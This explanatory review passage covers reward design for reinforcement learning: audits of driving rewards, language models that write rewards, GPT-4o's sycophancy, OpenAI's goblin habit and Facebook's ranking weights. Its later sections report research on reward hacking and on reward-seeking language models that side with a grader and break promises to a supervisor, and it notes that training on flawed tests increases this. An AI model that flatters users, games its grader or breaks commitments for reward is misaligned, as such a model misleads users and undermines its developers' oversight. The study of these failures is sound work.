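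Such low penalties can help the car learn. In the example, tolerating only one crash per 100,000 successful trips would require a penalty of a million points. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with that penalty it might learn never to move and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this concern, but point out that the best penalty for learning changes as the car improves, while the task stays the same. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives tolerably, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training.

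The shaping terms rewarded driving habits such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. One team did acknowledge that its racing car missed the fastest line because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

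Only one of the ten papers gave all four of the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Each of these can change the best policy, so readers of the other nine could not work out from the paper what behaviour the reward favoured.

The audit is limited because it covers research papers rather than commercial cars, Knox and colleagues chose the ten closely examined papers arbitrarily, and deciding whether a term counts as shaping takes some judgement. But the crash comparison needs only the full reward function and some arithmetic, so the original designers could have made it before training.

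### Language models as reward designers

Researchers increasingly use a language model to do the trial and error of reward design. In the simplest version, people write the reward terms and the model adjusts only their weights. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's o3 with a human expert on a racing game at the games company Electronic Arts. Both proposed new weights after seeing only a written summary of the previous results. This table gives the share of laps the resulting cars completed.

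| Revision | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The expert achieved a better result than the model, but then made one more revision that worsened it, after which 52% of the attempts ran out of time. The expert had made larger changes than the model throughout. This is a reason to keep the best version of a reward function rather than the last. The experiment had only one expert and one track, so it doesn't show whether people or models are better at writing reward functions in general.

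Other systems let the language model write the whole reward as a program. In Eureka, an influential example, the model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and sends statistics on how each reward term changed during training to the model. The model then revises that reward, and the cycle repeats.

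*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under the same conditions. In one round of Eureka from the paper, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks for faulty code, and the researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

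Chance in training may account for part of that range. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, separated variation due to chance from variation due to the reward. In a grid task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rates varied by 47.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between generated rewards, but by only 0.3 points when they retrained agents on the same reward. Chance mattered more in simulated tasks with continuous movement, which are closer to the robot arm.

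Wang and colleagues found that when a generated reward failed, the model had often misread what the environment's data meant. The other common fault, which they call reward flooding, was a bonus the agent could keep collecting without finishing the task, much as P25's agent collected points at the water. Language models also added shaping where it did harm. In a small grid with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the plain reward and 38.2% with a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt.

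When the researchers sent the model its own code, the training results and a diagnosis of the likely fault, success on the key-and-door task reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. But much of this gain came from listing the common faults in the prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt included the same advice, later revisions gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models. Having the model write four reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive with revising one.

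BIRD points in a similar direction. Its creators took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and tested each on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by success at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work.

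The comparison used nine tasks, so the estimates are imprecise and some of the other 26 choices may have small benefits. Still, the two best methods came from combining a few simple choices, and they outperformed more elaborate published methods. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and the researchers did not test whether the result holds for other models.

They also used EPIC, the distance measure described earlier, to test whether repeated revision brings a reward closer to the reference reward that people wrote for the benchmark. Over five rounds, the distance fell reliably in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies either, as the correlation between distance and performance was about zero. This fits the earlier finding that EPIC does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from.

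### High scores for strange behaviour

A better benchmark score is useful only if it reflects what people want. Two of BIRD's creators watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked.

On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the humanoids flailed wildly. To check whether the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The weakness was therefore in the human-written reference reward, and a better method of writing rewards would not fix it if it aimed at the same score.

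In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A viewer could easily miss this, since force doesn't show on video. The raters' judgements of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid.

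Only two people rated the clips, and both knew the purpose of the study, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The humanoid result doesn't depend much on their taste, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and hopping backwards clearly isn't walking. The naturalness ratings are much weaker evidence for the robot-arm and care tasks.

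In some systems, the judge is a language model that can interpret images, which saves human effort. In BIRD, such a judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On good policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. A method that relies on this judge will therefore be less reliable at choosing between candidates as they improve.

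### Checking a reward before training

Much of the time and computation spent on trial and error goes into training an agent to test each reward. Knox and colleagues' crash comparison needs no training, and the idea can be extended to many comparisons at once. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of what happens in one episode.

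Someone who knows the task, such as a doctor or a driving instructor, first compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better. The practitioner then computes the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and discount factor, and counts how often the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means full disagreement.

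Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with the returns used above, 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

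Unlike EPIC, the coefficient does not require a true reward to compare against. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. However, the coefficient weights every pair equally, so a score of 0.67 can hide a disagreement over whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash.

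The result also depends on which trajectories the person sees. Over 200 steps, P25's reward gives about 36 points to an agent that only drinks and at most about 18 to one that travels back and forth to eat. A single comparison would have exposed the error, but only if someone had thought to include an agent that only drinks. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 such trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

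The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 trajectories, participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% with an added chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower workload, 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. The test favoured the coefficient because the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task metric itself. Real experts make mistakes, and ranking the trajectories takes time that the study didn't count.

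Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Everyone could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

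The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never did.

Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. To spare people this work, the researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective, so that a neural network could learn a reward directly from the comparisons. In three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, the learned rewards matched or outperformed those from the usual way of training a reward model.

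## Deployed systems whose behaviour was traced to a reward choice

In a simulator, a practitioner who suspects a reward term can remove it and train the agent again. With a product that millions of people use, developers usually start from some strange behaviour and work backwards, and by then many other things have changed too. Tracing the behaviour to a reward takes three things:

1. a known change to the reward
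2. a matching change in behaviour, which comes after the change and goes in the direction the new reward favours
3. a comparison that excludes other causes.

Making a fair comparison is the hard part of tracing a behaviour to a reward choice. Ideally, the developers would train two versions of the system that differ only in the reward, and train each several times because chance in training can also alter behaviour. A change in behaviour that follows a change in reward is weak evidence on its own. For example, a chatbot might talk about goblins more often after its reward changes because a popular film about goblins came out that month.

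### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

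In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used memory, and fresher data. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

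Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the model can give a frank or a flattering answer, the reward puts the frank one ahead by 1 point, and each of three changes takes 0.4 points off that lead. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

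| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | under 0.01% |
| One | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see flattery in about one answer in 400.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the combined model's results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new reward signal came from much the same kind of evidence,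 so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could be expected to score well on both the reward and the A/B test.

Short tests can also miss effects that build up slowly. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that online platforms typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks. When Facebook removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, these users were more active after a month by most measures but less active after two years.

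Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says that users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts say that the company released the model because users seemed to like it.

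Rolling back the update restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the change in behaviour. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. Fully separating the effects of the three changes would require training eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI describes no such test and calls its explanation an early assessment. The Decoder reports that the restored March version also had problems with sycophancy, so the April changes cannot account for all of GPT-4o's flattery.

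### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation into why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

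The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly. But this pattern alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt asking for playful language could be enough to produce goblins.

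OpenAI took answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning and compared the scores of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave answers with these words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If these words had not affected the reward, one would expect about 50%.

This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, because it links one reward signal to one habit and holds the task constant. But answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and increased the goblins only as a side effect. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself mattered. The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the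 advantage was.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. (For example, if Nerdy answers went from 10 mentions per thousand to 30, other answers might have gone from 0.1 to 0.3.) OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. That is plausible, but anything else in the training run that favoured goblins could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would show whether the reward was responsible, but OpenAI does not report one.

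Reinforcement learning was not the only route. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and some of those examples come from earlier models. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain goblins.
3. The model produces goblins more often.
4. Some of its answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
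5. A model trained on that data becomes more inclined to mention goblins, and its answers can enter the next round of data.

By the last step, the habit no longer depends on the original reward. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

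OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI relied on a written instruction for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

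Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is only weak evidence that the reward had caused them. If Nerdy users had then seen goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds whatever the cause. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which of the two fixes had worked.

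### Facebook's ranking weights

Facebook's News Feed provides a longer record, but the numbers involved are ranking weights and not a reinforcement learning reward. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a platform typically predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post in various ways, then adds up the predictions:

score = w1·P(like) + w2·P(comment) + w3·P(reshare) + …

The full formula often has hundreds more terms. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. When the operator changes a weight, the order of the posts changes without any policy having to be trained on the new total. The operator still has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, much as the designer of the self-driving car had to set an exchange rate between minutes and dollars.

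In January 2018 Facebook refocused the feed on a measure it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes from internal documents how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. These were the values for the first half of 2018:

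| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, based on the same leaked documents, gives slightly different values for comments.

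With these values, and if the people involved are equally close, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments earns 160 points. A post that starts a quarrel, with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 long comments, earns 660. An insulting comment earns as many points as a condolence of the same length.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and politicians responding to the new algorithm by shifting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. The head of BuzzFeed complained that divisive posts were spreading widely while articles on self-care and animals struggled. These people had an interest in blaming Facebook, but parties in several countries gave similar accounts.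 A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, though the researchers had claimed much less than that.

Outsiders have tried to measure the effect with public data, and the weakest of their evidence relies on timing. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 paper that found shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic parties by the first half of 2019. The researchers said it was difficult to know the cause.

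Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, estimated what would have happened without the change. They collected posts from pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, fitted a statistical model to the data from before January 2018, and compared its forecast with the later data. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast, equivalent to a rise from 18% to about 21%. The number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast.

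Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data cover what pages and groups published, whether or not the feed showed it. The political share rose while the number of political posts stayed similar, which suggests that pages published fewer posts about other things. The forecast also can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effects of elections or other changes at Facebook. Zaman and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of the direction of the change, not as precise estimates.

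A comparison group helps with this problem. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to other posts. It assumes that both would have changed in proportion if Facebook had not changed the feed, and finds that later ranking changes strongly reduced the visibility of news. Zaman and colleagues found that the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent after Facebook began limiting political content in early 2021. The two results are compatible, since pages can keep publishing posts that few people see.

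Facebook, unlike outsiders, could change one weight for a random group of users. One term in the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this term for political and health posts helped to reduce false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. An internal plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, later proposed removing the term for all posts in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk of violence. Three groups, each with 1% of users, would get different changes to the treatment of reshares for a month, while another 1% served as a control. The document contains no results, but it describes a controlled comparison, which both OpenAI cases lack.

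Even a good experiment of this kind can miss how the weights change what people post. A political party writes the same posts for users in the test group and the control group, so if the weights lead it to write nastier posts, both groups see them and the comparison doesn't show the effect. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce posts. Before launching the MSI scale, Facebook ran three tests of it at various strengths on some of its users, and those tests would have had the same limitation.

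Facebook cut the weight on the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. Its researchers had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false and toxic posts. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from the same leaked documents, that after the weight went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to Metz, Facebook had planned to adjust other reaction weights and stop counting some comments at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison could not show that the change to the angry reaction alone caused the drop. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 partly by asking the communications department which would be easier to defend.

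### Small changes and distant effects

The GPT-4o case is the clearest warning that small changes to a reward can have large effects, although it has the weakest evidence for the effect of any single change. It fits the earlier courier example, in which the effect of changing a reward weight depended on how close the robot already was to switching routes. Facebook, by contrast, made a large change from the start when it counted a long comment as worth 30 likes.

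In OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, the new signals weakened an older one within the same training process. The goblin reward mattered more because its results entered the data for another training stage, where nobody weighed it against anything else. A developer who inspected only the reward weights could have spotted the first problem but not the second.

All three changes had effects outside the setting their designers had in mind. Thumbs ratings from everyday chats helped shape a model that people also consulted about deeply personal matters, a use that OpenAI says was not a primary focus at the time. The Nerdy reward affected answers to users who had never chosen that personality. Facebook's weights changed what political parties wrote, and everyone could see those posts, including users whose feeds had not changed.

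Some reward mistakes are easier for an operator to undo than others. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o within about a day because it had kept a copy. It could not do the same for GPT-5.5, which had learned from data that already contained references to goblins. Facebook could set a ranking weight to zero at any time, but it could not make a political party's social media team go back to writing positive posts.

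## How far the reward determines what an agent learns

Experiments with simulated agents allow cleaner comparisons than OpenAI or Facebook could make with live products, because researchers can train agents that differ only in their rewards, or give different agents the same reward. These experiments can test two claims. The strong claim is that the reward determines the policy, so anyone who knows the reward can predict how the trained agent will behave. The weak claim is that changing only the reward changes the policy. The evidence contradicts the strong claim and supports the weak one for many changes of reward, but not all.

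### Agents that differ only in their rewards

Some researchers use the weak claim to produce varied agents. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, needed varied partners to test language models in a cooperative cooking game. They trained 12 partners with the same network, algorithm and number of steps (3 million), and varied only the reward. Every partner received the team's reward, with points added or subtracted for particular chores.

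| Group | Chores with two possible weights | Chore with a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Plating ingredients, washing plates: −30 or +20 each | Delivering dishes: +20 |
| Cooking | Chopping, putting rice in the pot: −30 or +20 each | Grilling meat: +20 |
| Sourcing | Fetching mushrooms, fetching rice: −15 or +10 each | Fetching meat: +10 |

Each group has four partners, one for each combination of the two weights that vary. One logistics partner gains 20 points for washing a plate and another loses 30, so the second has a strong reason to leave the washing to its teammate.

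Goel and colleagues do not report how often each partner did each chore, but the scores suggest that the groups behaved differently. In one of the three kitchens, all eight agents paired with the partners scored highest with the logistics group and lowest with the cooking group. For example, the agent GAMMA averaged 1,189 points with logistics partners, 692 with sourcing partners and 360 with cooking partners. The researchers trained only one policy for each reward, so chance in training may explain part of the difference.

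Some changes of reward have no such effect. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed proxy rewards to see which would make agents behave badly. Their agents drove cars on a simulated road, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers also defined a true reward for each task, which they used to judge the agents but not to train them.

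Some proxies had the right terms but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others used a different measure of the same goal, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One proxy measured speed only near the point where cars merge. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on each proxy, the largest with a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

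| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measure limited to one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four proxies with wrong weights did no harm. Similarly, many changes to the courier robot's weights did not change its route. Nine proxies are too few to tell which kind of flaw is most dangerous in general.

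In one of the abrupt cases, the agent controlled cars that had to join a highway from a ramp, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

An invented example shows how stopping cars on the ramp can raise the average speed but lengthen the average commute. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge, the highway cars drive at 20 metres per second and the ramp cars at 15, an average of 19.5. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars drive at 25 metres per second and the average rises to 22.7. But if the stopped cars take ten minutes to cover their kilometre, the average commute rises from 52 seconds to 91. A stopped car's speed counts as zero however long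 it waits, so the average speed doesn't reflect how much its commute grows.

Two of the five failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political harm of strict rules when few people were visibly ill. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the treatment that Pan and colleagues count as worse.

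### One reward, different learners

Pan and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against the strong claim, because the small network that merged and the large one that blocked the ramp were trained on the same reward. Factors other than network size also mattered. A traffic agent given finer control of its acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when training went on for longer, so a practitioner who tested that reward only in short runs would have missed the problem.

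Checking that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have given much protection either, because in most cases the two were still clearly positively correlated across episodes after the agent had learned to exploit the difference between them.

What an agent learns also depends on the policy it starts with. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers used GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, to train a very simple policy, in effect a table of probabilities. The reward depended only on the quality of each action. Some actions had a trait that did not affect the reward but was more or less common among good actions. The researchers kept the reward the same and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait spread in some runs and declined in others.

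The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, accounts for these changes. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the trait's share changes in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the trait's current share. Suppose answers that mention goblins score half a point higher on average. If half of all answers mention goblins, the expression equals 0.125. If only 1 in 100 does, it equals about 0.005, so the habit grows 25 times more slowly. If no answer mentions goblins, it equals zero, and the habit cannot grow however generously the reward would treat it.

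*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration, the trying out of different actions during training, determines which policies the reward evaluates. Two language models trained with the same reward can develop different habits because one sometimes tries a behaviour that the other never does.

### The same reward in training, different aims afterwards

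Agents that earn the same return in training may behave differently once conditions change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right reached it. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for an aim its designer did not intend.

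The reward in this case was correct, unlike Pan and colleagues' proxies, since the designer wanted the agent to collect the coin. But the training levels could not distinguish seeking the coin from running right. If every level has the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right both earn 1 point per level, and more training does not favour either. If the coin is out of the runner's path in 1 level out of 100, the runner's average falls to 0.99, which gives the coin-seeker a slight advantage in training.

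Adding more varied levels may not help if the unintended aim is the reward itself. A language model's answers are scored by an automated process called a grader, and the model can learn to work out what the grader will reward and then do that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, but it scores higher where the grader makes a mistake.

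To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each believed about its grader. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on the first set would break the promise more often than the other if the model sided with the grader, and less often if it sided with the leadership.

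Simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without any safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward task completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
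|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion, so this belief hardly changed its behaviour. Most of the difference between the two copies came from the one that believed the grader rewarded honesty, which usually kept its promise.

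Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents were mostly about harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed little during training. The trend is therefore unlikely to be just a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents better.

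Training a model to cheat made it much more reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference. In a version trained to exploit flawed tests, the shift was 86 points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This attempt did not reproduce the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not produce a reward-seeker.

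### Training on many rewards at once

Such differences may be partly due to how varied the training is. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe a mathematical framework they developed for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

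A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either with a trick that works only there or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward. Reward-seeking works on every task but starts out a million times less likely than the trick. Each update doubles the relative weight of every strategy that would have succeeded on that task. After 24 updates on a single task, both weights have doubled 24 times, so reward-seeking is still a million times less likely. If the developer instead spreads the 24 updates evenly over 12 tasks, each with its own trick, the weight of each trick doubles only twice. The weight of reward-seeking still doubles 24 times, which makes it about four times as likely as the trick on every task.

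*Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis with a more careful toy model. In this model, the more diverse the training was, the rarer reward-seeking could be at the start and still dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor. How well this describes real language models depends on whether reward-seeking really works equally well on every task, and on how much extra reasoning it takes.

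The prediction matters to anyone who trains one agent on many rewards in order to adjust it later. Such an agent should be sensitive to which reward applies, but it may rely on the wrong clues to find out. Suppose a courier robot receives weights for speed and care as an input, but in training every high weight on care came with a hospital address. The robot could earn full reward by reading the address and ignoring the weights. It would then drive carelessly when a customer at an ordinary address asked for care. Choosing the weights independently of the address during training would remove this shortcut.

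For language models, the misleading clue may be a sign that a grader is present. This clue is harder to remove because every training task has some kind of grader.

### How far cheating spreads

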